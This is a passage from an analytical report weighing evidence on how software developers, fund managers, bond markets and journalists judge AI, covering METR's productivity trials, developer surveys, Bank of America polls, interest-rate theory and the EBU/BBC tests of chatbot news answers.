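| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

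Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The returning developers' shift from a 19% loss to an 18% saving is probably too large to be due to chance alone. Better tools could explain it, but so could more practice with them, or differences in who came back and which tasks they submitted.

In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity gain. He points out that many developers now refuse to work without AI, so METR couldn't recruit a normal comparison group. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made working without AI even less attractive.

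Suppose that a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. If she submits only the six, because she won't risk doing the others by hand, the experiment will find a saving of 5%. The average over all her work would be

$$0.6 \times 5\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 23\%.$$

METR accepts that the true speed-up could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from its data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for them, which raises the estimated overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. Its author chose values that favour a large effect to see how much selection might matter, and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess. METR concludes, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), that AI probably sped developers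 up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are "only very weak evidence" of how much more. That seems right. The follow-up is a good reason to stop citing the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement figure.

METR has since turned partly to surveys, even though its first trial showed that people estimate their own speed badly. In a survey from May, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI increased respondents' speed and the value of what they produced. The two can differ greatly. A developer who builds a report in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but has gained little if she would never have spent ten hours on it. METR calls such surveys a flawed but useful addition to other evidence, since they are cheap and can cover work that is hard to study in an experiment.

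### Output at whole companies

Studies inside companies cover many more people but measure output less precisely. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes a paper from February 2025 that combined three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large American company. The companies gave a random selection of 4,867 developers access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for two to eight months. Those who used it completed about 26% more tasks a week.

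That figure is adjusted for people who had access to the tool but never used it. If access raises average output by 13%, for example, and half of those with access use the tool, it raises users' output by 13% ÷ 0.5, or 26%, assuming access has no effect on the rest.

A developer who completes 26% more tasks in the same hours spends about 21% less time on each. METR's developers wrongly believed they had saved almost exactly that much. The company experiments may have found a real gain because they included less experienced people, who benefited more from AI in several earlier studies. Some of the gain may also come from how companies count tasks, since a developer can split one job into two.

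More recent company figures are less informative about productivity. Uber reported in August 2026 that AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, accounted for more than 70% of its proposed code changes. Libnanews points out that one change may correct a spelling mistake while another replaces a payment system, so the share of changes doesn't show how much of the work AI did. The figure is also self-reported and has no comparison group.

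Many employers don't measure the time AI saves. In the JetBrains survey, 51% of technical managers said that their organisation tracked how much text its AI tools processed, but only 30% considered this one of the most useful measures, according to *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), on the Japanese technology site @IT. While 39% called time saved a useful measure, only 28% said that their organisation tracked it. In organisations that didn't measure the return on their AI spending, 40% of managers were still satisfied with it. They may be right, but their satisfaction isn't reliable evidence of a return, since METR's developers were satisfied too.

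### How far developers trust AI's output

The largest survey of engineers' opinions is the annual one by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses between 23 June and 5 August. Of those who answered the question about attitudes, 62% viewed using AI tools in their work favourably and 22% unfavourably.

| How far respondents trust AI's output at work | Share |
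|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers and reports that 87% have some trust in AI, up from 31% the year before. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 2025 question was about trust in the accuracy of AI's output, with answers ranging from high trust to high distrust. Someone who trusts AI only after checking its work could well have chosen "distrust" on that scale. In 2026, only 23% chose one of the two answers that involve trusting AI with many tasks.

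Developers' habits fit this conditional trust. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% use it to find faults, but only 20% use it to release, run or repair systems that customers are using. Developers can spot and fix mistakes more easily in code they know well.

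But checking AI's code takes time, which may help explain why a tool can write code quickly and still save little time overall. In the JetBrains survey, IT之家 reports, 76% of regular AI users said they coded faster, but 58% of developers said they spent more time reviewing AI's output and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. The code-quality company Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work, and @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% didn't fully trust AI's code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

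### Beginners and veterans

Experienced developers are more critical of AI than newer ones. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 20% of the most experienced group highly distrusted AI output (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, 2025). In the 2026 JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience considered AI's solutions better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more.

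Beginners and veterans could both be judging the same tool accurately, because respondents compared AI with themselves and beginners usually write worse code. It's surprising that the gap is only 13 points and that nearly half of the veterans rate AI's solutions above their own.

Developers who distrust AI output can still overestimate how much time it saves them. The developers in METR's trial were experienced, and their projects had strict code review. They could have caught every mistake the AI made and still misjudged how long that took.

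### Who ran the surveys and who answered

Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes its survey mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. The respondents are therefore volunteers who tend to use the site. This may skew the results more each year, because many developers now ask AI simple questions instead of visiting, and those who rely on AI most may never see the invitation. Responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Fewer than half of that year's respondents answered the questions on trust and attitudes in the 103-question survey.

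Changes in question wording make trends hard to follow. In 2025, about 79% of respondents said they used AI tools in their development process (Stack Overflow, 2025). In 2026, about 83% ticked at least one kind of AI tool that they used in their job. On these figures, the share of people who use AI at all has barely changed. Stack Overflow writes that AI use has "skyrocketed", which may be true of hours of use per day.

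A different group of volunteers was less favourable about AI in almost the same weeks. The State of Devs survey ran from 5 July to 5 September 2026 and had 5,463 respondents. The counts in *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026) show that 50% of those who answered the question on AI felt positive about it and 39% negative (42% in the article's text). The negative share is nearly twice that in Stack Overflow's survey, but the State of Devs question was broader, and a person can like a coding tool and dislike what AI does to art or employment.

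Most of these surveys come from companies with something to sell.

| Survey | What the organiser sells | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | Data for AI developers, and software that supplies AI with a company's knowledge | 30,903 volunteers in 169 countries |
| JetBrains | Programming tools | 28,945 developers in 198 countries and regions |
| Sonar | Software that checks code quality | Over 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year |

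Sonar benefits if people worry about faulty AI code. Stack Overflow benefits if developers want AI to cite its sources, and 93% of its respondents called such citations at least somewhat important. Neither finding is necessarily wrong, but each company chose its own questions. AI companies also pay for some of this research. daily.dev reports that Stack Overflow worked with OpenAI on a smaller survey of about 900 people about learning.

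Engineers surveyed by their own AI company about its tools may own shares in the company and report to managers who want good news. They also get new models before customers do and can ask the people who built them for help. A large gain in such a survey could be real for those engineers and still be a poor guide to what a programmer at a bank would gain. Even if everybody answers honestly, METR's first trial is a reason to treat a self-reported gain as an opinion until someone has timed the work.

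### Jobs, wider risks and an employees' letter

Developer surveys cover job loss more often than catastrophe. In Stack Overflow's survey, 17% of respondents were concerned that AI might replace them, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. In the State of Devs survey, 26% thought they would likely have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, though those reasons need not involve AI.

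On wider risks, people often cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed at its launch. That is far more people than any interview study of company researchers reached, and employees who sign a public letter about their own industry may be taking a risk. The number of signatures suggests that concern inside these companies extends beyond a few safety researchers.

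The letter can't show what share of employees agree with it. If 11,000 people had the chance to sign, 10% did, and if 55,000 had the chance, 2% did. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one sentence or never seen the letter. A letter also doesn't record disagreement, unlike the latest AI Impacts survey, in which faster progress was as popular as slower progress.

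An anonymous survey of 400 randomly selected employees, with a high response rate, would reveal more about opinion in the companies than another thousand signatures. It would estimate the share who agreed to within about 5 percentage points.

### Whether stronger tools change people's minds

Karpathy argues that people who pay for coding agents see a different technology from people who try free chatbots. This would explain much of the disagreement between engineers and the public. The best evidence for his argument comes from the JetBrains surveys. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026) reports that 37% of developers who often use coding agents think AI could eventually replace human developers completely. Nearly a quarter of all developers think so, up from 8% in 2024, and those who rarely or never use agents are far more sceptical.

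Developers have also become more willing to hand work to AI as the tools have improved. The share who would let AI write an application's main logic rose from 18% in spring 2025 to 50% a year later. For writing tests, the share rose from 55% to 75%. The share who would hand over code review completely rose less, from 33% to 43%.

Stack Overflow's figures show the same pattern, but milder. Among daily AI users, 71% view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. If about half the respondents are daily users, the figure for the others would be roughly 53%. In the survey about learning, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier, compared with 38% of daily users.

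These are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. People who already think highly of AI are more likely to pay for it and use it every day, while those who find it useless stop. The kind of work a developer does also matters, because someone who builds simple websites may get more from an agent, use it more and have better reason to expect replacement. Most of these comparisons are between developers, nearly all of whom have tried AI at work, so they are weak evidence about a teacher or a nurse who has only used a free chatbot.

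An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit people who use only free chatbots, randomly give half of them a paid coding agent and some training for three months, and ask everyone the same questions before and after. If 25% of people without the agent would say AI could replace programmers, and 35% of people with it would, the researchers would need about 330 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

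Karpathy's explanation involves both the strength of the model and the kind of work, so the researchers would need to separate their effects. They could give each participant either a strong or a weak model, to use for either programming or writing. If he is right, the strong model should change opinions much more among participants who program with it than among those who write with it.

Researchers should also test whether the new opinions are more accurate, because exposure to stronger AI could make people more impressed without making them better judges of it. METR's developers had paid tools and months of practice, and they still held a strong but wrong opinion about what those tools did for them. Before and after the three months, participants could predict which of 50 tasks the best available system would complete, and the researchers could then run the tasks and score the predictions.

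Some employers could run a version of this test cheaply. A company that can't give everyone a new tool at once can choose the first users at random, then survey the whole staff before the rest receive it. The three companies in the Copilot experiments chose users in a similar way to measure output.

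## Investors' surveys and market prices

Investors who misjudge AI lose money, whereas engineers can misjudge for months how much time it saves them, as METR's first trial showed, without a direct financial penalty. This is a reason to look at what investors pay for shares and bonds as well as what they say in surveys. Both kinds of evidence are much more informative about expected profits than about what AI will be able to do or how dangerous it could become.

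### Believing in AI and in a bubble

An investor who buys shares in an AI company has to judge whether AI will be capable, whether this company will profit from it, and whether the share price already allows for those profits. Suppose she is certain that AI will do most office work by 2035. The stock market values a leading AI company at $1 trillion. She sees an even chance that it keeps its lead, which would make it worth $1.4 trillion today, and an even chance that cheaper rivals take most of its profits, which would make it worth $0.2 trillion. Her estimate of its value, in trillions of dollars, is

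$$0.5 \times 1.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.8.$$

She will tell a pollster that the shares are overpriced, although she has no doubts about the technology.

In August 2025, Sam Altman agreed that investors were overhyping AI and compared the excitement with the dot-com boom, according to Quartz's *AI stock boom is a bubble, fund managers say in BofA survey*. In January 2025, he had said that AGI would probably arrive by January 2029. Both views can be true, since the internet transformed commerce even though many people who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost most of their money.

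*Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*, an informal poll at an AI conference, found similarly mixed views. Asked when an expert committee would declare that AGI had arrived, respondents most often said 2030. OpenAI ranked second both among the private technology companies they most wanted to invest in and among the start-ups they would bet against.

### A year of fund manager surveys

Bank of America polls professional fund managers every month. In November 2025, 53% of the 172 managers polled, who together managed $475 billion, said that AI shares were already in a bubble, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*. The bank also asks which risk to markets worries managers most.

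| Survey | Share naming an AI bubble as the biggest risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 33% |
| November 2025 | 45% |
| August 2026 | 32% |
| October 2026 | 23% |
| November 2026 | 34% |

These shares are a poor measure of how many managers believe in a bubble, because they also depend on what else worries them. Kommersant's *Bank of America* reports that the top answer in September and October 2026, at 31–33%, was an uncontrolled rise in bond yields. In November only 13% chose it. Some managers may have switched to the AI bubble because they stopped worrying about bonds, without changing their minds about AI.

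The latest round ran from 6 to 12 November 2026. It had 193 participants, of whom 169 answered the global questions, according to *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes. Besides the 34% who named an AI bubble as the main danger to markets, 31% named a credit event at one of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. A credit event is a failure to repay debt or something close to it. About two-thirds of managers therefore saw the main danger in AI shares or in the debts of companies building for AI.

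Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that a record net 38% of the investors surveyed thought companies were investing too much. The net figure is the share who said "too much" minus the share who said "too little", so 38% could mean 50% against 12%. The share who expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months was 52%, up from 30% in October.

The managers had also acted on their doubts. The share holding more technology stock than their benchmark index, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12% in a month, the steepest drop since June 2006. But those holding more still outnumbered those holding less. Managers overall kept only 3.6% of their assets in cash, and only about 3% expected a recession within a year.

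Globes suggests that the managers are more worried about prices and the scale of investment than about the technology. That seems likely, since managers who thought AI was useless would be unlikely to still favour technology shares. But none of these answers directly measures belief in the technology. Semiconductor shares had already fallen 27% since early October, so the managers may also have been reacting to the market instead of predicting it.

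In the August round, nearly two-thirds of investors wanted clearer evidence that AI was making money before they bought more AI shares, according to Mint's *Investors ditch semiconductor bets as AI bubble fears rise*. An investor can be waiting for evidence that a product makes money while a programmer is amazed by what it can do.

### Why interest rates might reveal more than share prices

*Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* gives two reasons why share prices might not show whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. The company that builds the technology may not be publicly traded. And if transformative AI raised interest rates, future profits would be worth less today. A profit of $100 due in 20 years is worth about $38 now at an interest rate of 5%, but only $6 at 15%, so the profit would have to be about six times as large to keep the share price the same.

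Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, recommend watching long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be ten times richer in 20 years have little reason to save today and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. If either belief were common, borrowers would compete for fewer savings and interest rates would rise.

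The standard formula is

$$r = \rho + \gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), and $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term $\gamma$, usually called risk aversion, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Chow and colleagues set $\rho$ at 1% and $\gamma$ at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30%, their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a risk of 2% a year would raise a 2% rate to about 4%.

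In the blog post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue that investors considered such AI unlikely.

To test whether growth raises interest rates, the economists used inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from professional economists covering 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. This supports the theory for ordinary differences in growth, but nobody has data on how bond markets behave before growth of 30%.

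### How small a chance the bond market could hide

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of transformative AI. They are much weaker evidence that investors dismiss it, as the same formula shows. Suppose growth is 1% a year for 20 years and then, with probability $p$, jumps to 30% for the next ten. A bond that pays $1 after 30 years would be worth about $0.55 today if investors were sure that growth would stay at 1%, and $0.03 if they were sure of the jump. Its price is

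$$(1-p) \times 0.55 + p \times 0.03,$$

and the interest rate follows from the price.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

A 10% chance of extinction within the 30 years would have almost the same effect as a 10% chance of the jump. An ageing population or a change in government borrowing could easily hide a rise of a third of a percentage point. So an investor could agree with the median AI researcher about the risk of extinction, and nobody could tell from the level of interest rates.

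### Objections to the theory

AI could make the future more uncertain as well as richer, and people save more when they are uncertain. Chow and colleagues include this in a longer version of the formula:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 \operatorname{Var}(g).$$

If $\gamma$ is 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by 2 points. But if the standard deviation of growth is 10 percentage points, the last term lowers the rate by 2 points, and the two effects cancel.

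A second objection is that AI may not enrich the people who buy bonds. If AI's profits go to shareholders while workers fear for their wages, the workers may save more in safe assets. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of such a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University. In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to almost zero.

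The effect of growth on interest rates also depends on what people can buy with their new wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" isn't a single thing, and Chow and colleagues concede a version of this point. If growth only gave people more of what they already have, an extra dollar would soon mean little to them. If it brought new goods, such as treatments that slow ageing, rich people might still value an extra dollar highly and want to save. In that case, growth would not raise interest rates, although a risk of extinction still would.

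Some critics doubt that a fear of extinction would make people spend. Someone who borrows heavily because she expects the world to end will be in serious trouble if it doesn't, so she may prefer to plan for the futures in which she survives. The formula partly allows for this, which is why a 10% chance of extinction has a small effect in the example. But it still assumes that people act on the risk, and many who tell pollsters they worry about AI probably haven't changed how much they save for retirement.

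I think Maresca's objection is the most serious. If capable AI could either raise or lower interest rates depending on who owns it, a low rate alone doesn't show that investors expect little from AI.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to get around this by examining US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. A bond's yield is the interest rate a buyer earns at the current price, and it falls when investors bid up that price. The latest version of the paper, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

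Long-term yields fell around the AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop began before the release dates, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

To see whether chance could explain this, the economists repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change this large would come up about 4% of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For 30 days on either side, the figure is about 13%. The shorter window is the better test because 16 of the 30 release dates are in 2025, so the longer windows cover every trading day of that year, which makes it hard to separate AI news from everything else that moved bonds.

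Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus moved their date for general AI closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). Yields fell clearly only around the releases where the date moved closer. GPT-4 came out four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which could also have affected yields, but the result didn't depend on any single date.

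Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved consistently around the releases, which is one reason for caution. It would be odd if news about AI moved 20-year government bonds but not the shares of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, unless investors had already expected the news to help the company.

### What the falling yields could mean

In the simple theory, yields rise if investors expect explosive growth or extinction, so falling yields suggest that investors came to see these outcomes as less likely. When an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper appeared, covering only 2023 and 2024, Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No". In the latest version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors may take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because something about AI is evidently moving bond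 prices.

Their own estimates make the simple reading implausible. With $\gamma$ at 2, that reading implies that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. That is more than half of the 2.5% growth that economists forecast. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points, or about 2.9 points in total. Because a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to start in November 2022 with a yearly chance of at least 2.9%, or nearly 60% over 30 years, and hardly anyone believes that they did.

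Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post written with Hanno Lustig, offer a more cheerful explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending, so good news about AI makes US government debt safer and its buyers accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their figures, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over the 15 days around a release, so by their method

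$$0.1 \times \frac{0.09}{0.7} \approx 0.013.$$

The average release would then have raised investors' growth expectations by about 0.013 points, whereas under the simple theory the same movement in bonds implies a fall of 0.049 points.

The price of insurance against a US government default doesn't support this explanation. It should have fallen around the releases if investors thought the debt had become safer, but Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change. Kung and Paron also admit that Congress might use the extra revenue for tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

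Maresca's model could also explain the falling yields, as could a related theory in which wealthy shareholders save most of their AI gains and put some of the money into bonds. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. Open models presumably spread the gains more widely, so this difference may support theories about concentrated wealth, but that is only one possible reading of a small number of releases.

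Some professional investors already think AI could lower interest rates. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* argues that AI may do so for some years through extra saving and healthier public finances, even if it eventually raises growth. PIMCO invests in bonds, so this forecast suits its business.

### Company values that LEAP's panel expected

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP's panel forecast how much leading AI and technology companies would be worth per employee. The figure was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. These forecasts imply growth of about 7% a year until 2030 and about 5% a year after that, so the median expert expected neither very rapid growth nor a lasting crash.

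The median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less at the end of 2026, and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. This range is wide for a date only a year away, and it includes a small fall and a rise of nearly 50%.

Some company values soon rose much faster. PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) lists Anthropic at $183 billion at one funding round and $380 billion at the next, in February 2026, and OpenAI at $840 billion in the same month. These figures don't show that the panel was too cautious, because LEAP's measure divides by the number of staff, so the ratio stays the same if a company doubles both its value and its workforce. Two fast-growing companies also can't represent the whole group, and values can fall quickly too, as semiconductor shares did in autumn 2026.

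The panel also forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. Each would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 140 times the starting figure. The median years were 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters, and all three groups gave it a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2027. So the experts expected ordinary growth at large companies, but they also expected a few tiny companies of a kind that doesn't exist today to appear within seven years.

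Panellists again gave different reasons for similar forecasts. Some attributed high valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others thought that AI agents would let companies multiply their revenue without hiring.

### Losses that nobody could collect on

Markets put a price on many disasters. An investor who expects a hurricane can sell shares in insurers and make money if she is right. She can't profit from correctly predicting that AI will kill everyone, because a contract that pays $1 million after human extinction is worthless to both buyer and seller.

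An investor who sees a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years could borrow money now and spend it. She should be willing to promise $111 for every $100 she would otherwise have to repay, since she sees only a 90% chance of having to repay it. That adds only about one percentage point of interest a year, so a lender would have trouble telling her from someone who is simply short of money.

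Andrews and Farboodi test whether changing fears of extinction could fully explain their result by comparing two government bonds that pay out on the same day, one with a fixed payment and one whose payment rises with inflation. If investors come to think it more likely that nobody will be alive to collect, both bonds lose the same fraction of their value, so the ratio between their prices stays the same. The ratio did change for long-term bonds around AI releases, so something else must have moved the prices, such as expected inflation, though fears of extinction could still have played some part.

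Prices also fail to reflect the risk of many disasters that people would survive. Shareholders care about harm to others mainly when it reduces profits, through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. An epidemic that killed millions of people in poor countries might barely affect the value of an American software company. If a few firms or governments used AI to take power from everyone else, shares in those firms might even rise.

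The main surveys that ask for probabilities of an AI catastrophe, including AI Impacts and LEAP, don't report investors as a separate group. The top AI risks in Bank of America's survey are a bubble and a default. A manager who thinks AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity and one who thinks the idea is absurd could both answer "AI bubble" and hold the same shares.

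## Journalists' surveys, news coverage and commentary

Journalists publish thousands of articles about AI, but these are poor evidence of what journalists themselves believe. A reporter who considers chatbots overrated still has to cover a major new model on the day it comes out. She will probably quote the company that built it, and an editor may write the headline.

Surveys are a better guide to journalists' views on AI than a few well-known columns, because many journalists answer the same question in a survey, while each columnist argues for their own view.

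### What UK journalists fear

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, published in late 2025, reports a survey of 1,004 journalists. Of these, 62% saw AI as a large or very large threat to journalism, and 15% as a large or very large opportunity. Five percent saw it as both, and 29% saw it as neither.

Between August and November 2024, the researchers emailed 18,263 people picked at random from a database of journalists. About 5.5% were in the final sample, although the true response rate is somewhat higher because many emails never arrived. Men made up a larger share of respondents than of the profession in census figures, perhaps because men are more interested in AI. That imbalance hardly matters here, since 62% of men and 61% of women called AI a large threat. Those who answered may still differ in other ways from those who didn't.

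These answers are about journalism and don't show how capable journalists think AI is. A reporter may call AI a threat because it writes well enough to replace her, or because it writes badly and publishers will use it anyway. The survey also had no questions about when machines will match people or how likely a catastrophe is, so nobody can compare its results with the dates and probabilities that AI researchers gave AI Impacts.

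Sixty percent of the journalists were extremely concerned about AI's effect on public trust in journalism, 57% about its effect on accuracy and 54% about its effect on originality. A quarter were extremely concerned about AI accidentally exposing personal data.

### Use, knowledge and seniority

The Reuters Institute reports that 56% of the journalists it surveyed used AI for work at least once a week, but that figure depends on how the researchers asked. When they first asked how often the journalists worked with AI in general, 34% said at least weekly and 36% said never. They then listed 31 tasks, such as transcribing an interview, and asked the same people how often they used AI for each. The weekly share rose to 56% and the "never" share fell to 16%. The researchers think the list reminded people of uses they had forgotten. Some respondents may also not have thought of automatic transcription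 as AI until they saw it on the list.

Most of this use was routine. Forty-nine percent of the journalists used AI for transcription or captions at least once a month, while 12% used it to check facts or sources and 10% to write first drafts. Many therefore judged AI in late 2024 without having relied on it for the hardest parts of their job.

Daily users were much more favourable, with 45% calling AI a large opportunity and 48% a large threat. The survey team identified them from the general question, which gave a group of only about 110 people, so chance could move either figure by about nine points. As with software engineers, enthusiasm could as easily cause daily use as result from it. Senior managers were also more positive than other journalists (34% saw a large opportunity), and they are often the people who decide to bring AI into a newsroom.

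Journalists who knew more about AI, as measured by six true-or-false questions, were more likely than average to see it as an opportunity, but they also worried more about its ethical consequences. Journalists who used AI daily worried considerably less. A survey that measured only whether journalists were "familiar with AI" would mix these two groups and could miss both patterns.

AI also doesn't seem to have freed journalists for more interesting work. Those who used it more often were more likely to say they spent too much time on low-level tasks, and those who never used it were the most satisfied with their time for complex and creative work. Perhaps checking and correcting AI's output adds chores, or journalists with many chores turn to AI for help. Each journalist answered the survey only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

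### Executives and newspapers since then

Three-quarters of the news executives surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) expected AI agents to have a large or very large effect on the news industry. According to AI News Dashboard, a site that collects news about AI in journalism, the sample was 280 executives in 51 countries.

A large effect could be harmful. According to the same site, publishers expected the number of readers arriving from search engines to fall by another 43% within three years, after a drop of a third in 2025. The executives also hoped to earn money by licensing their articles to AI companies. Their answer shows that they take AI's effect on their business seriously, whether or not they think it writes well.

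Newspapers' use of AI is another clue to how journalists judge it. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an AI detector over 186,000 articles published on the websites of 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, and it classified about 9% as partly or wholly written by AI (*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*). The flagged articles were more common in small local papers and on subjects like weather. This is evidence that AI was good enough for some routine work, but weaker evidence of what journalists think of it, because an editor with few staff may publish an AI-written weather report without admiring it. The detector can also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about one of the nine percentage points would be false positives.

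### Journalists grade the chatbots

The most direct evidence of how journalists judge AI's abilities comes from two tests in which they graded its answers to questions about the news. The BBC published the first in February 2025. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger one with the BBC and published it that October.

Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact. They evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and the main analysis used 2,709.

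| Problem | All four assistants | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| At least one significant issue | 45% | 76% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 31% | 72% |
| Major accuracy issue | 20% | |

EBU and BBC give the Gemini sourcing figure, and DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives its overall rate of 76%. Gemini raised the average a great deal. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the average rate for the other three was

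$$\frac{4 \times 45 - 76}{3} \approx 35\%.$$

The same calculation gives about 17% for significant sourcing problems. Those lower figures are a better guide than the headline 45% to what AI could do with the news in 2025, since the relevant test of what is possible is the best available product. The headline figure is more relevant to what the public was getting.

An answer could also be correct and still have a "significant issue" because it credited the wrong broadcaster. Such an error matters a lot to the BBC, whose reputation suffers when people blame it for a claim it never made. In early 2025 Apple suspended its AI-written news alerts after inaccurate ones went out under the BBC's logo. A reader who only wants to know what happened might care more about the share of answers with major accuracy problems, which was still high at 20%.

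The broadcasters have an interest in the result because AI assistants use their journalism to compete with them for readers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that the EBU and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. Journalists are well qualified to spot a misquoted source, but they may also grade a rival strictly. DW's journalists found significant problems in 53% of the answers they marked. The difference from the overall rate could come from the questions, the language or the graders, and partly from chance.

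The choice of free products also limits the result, for the reason Karpathy gave about people who judge AI by free chatbots. News questions are also unusually hard for a language model, because the answer may have changed since its training and it has to find and read current reports. A model can make many errors on news questions and still do excellent work in programming or mathematics.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first round, but the EBU and BBC concluded that they were still not a reliable way to get news. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly. The products have changed since then, so the 45% figure shouldn't serve as an error rate for assistants in late 2026.

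### How researchers measure the tone of coverage

Researchers usually study news coverage through content analysis, in which people or software classify articles according to written rules. For *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen trained three graduate students to classify 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The students classified some of the same articles separately to check that they agreed. Their agreement scores were generally above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

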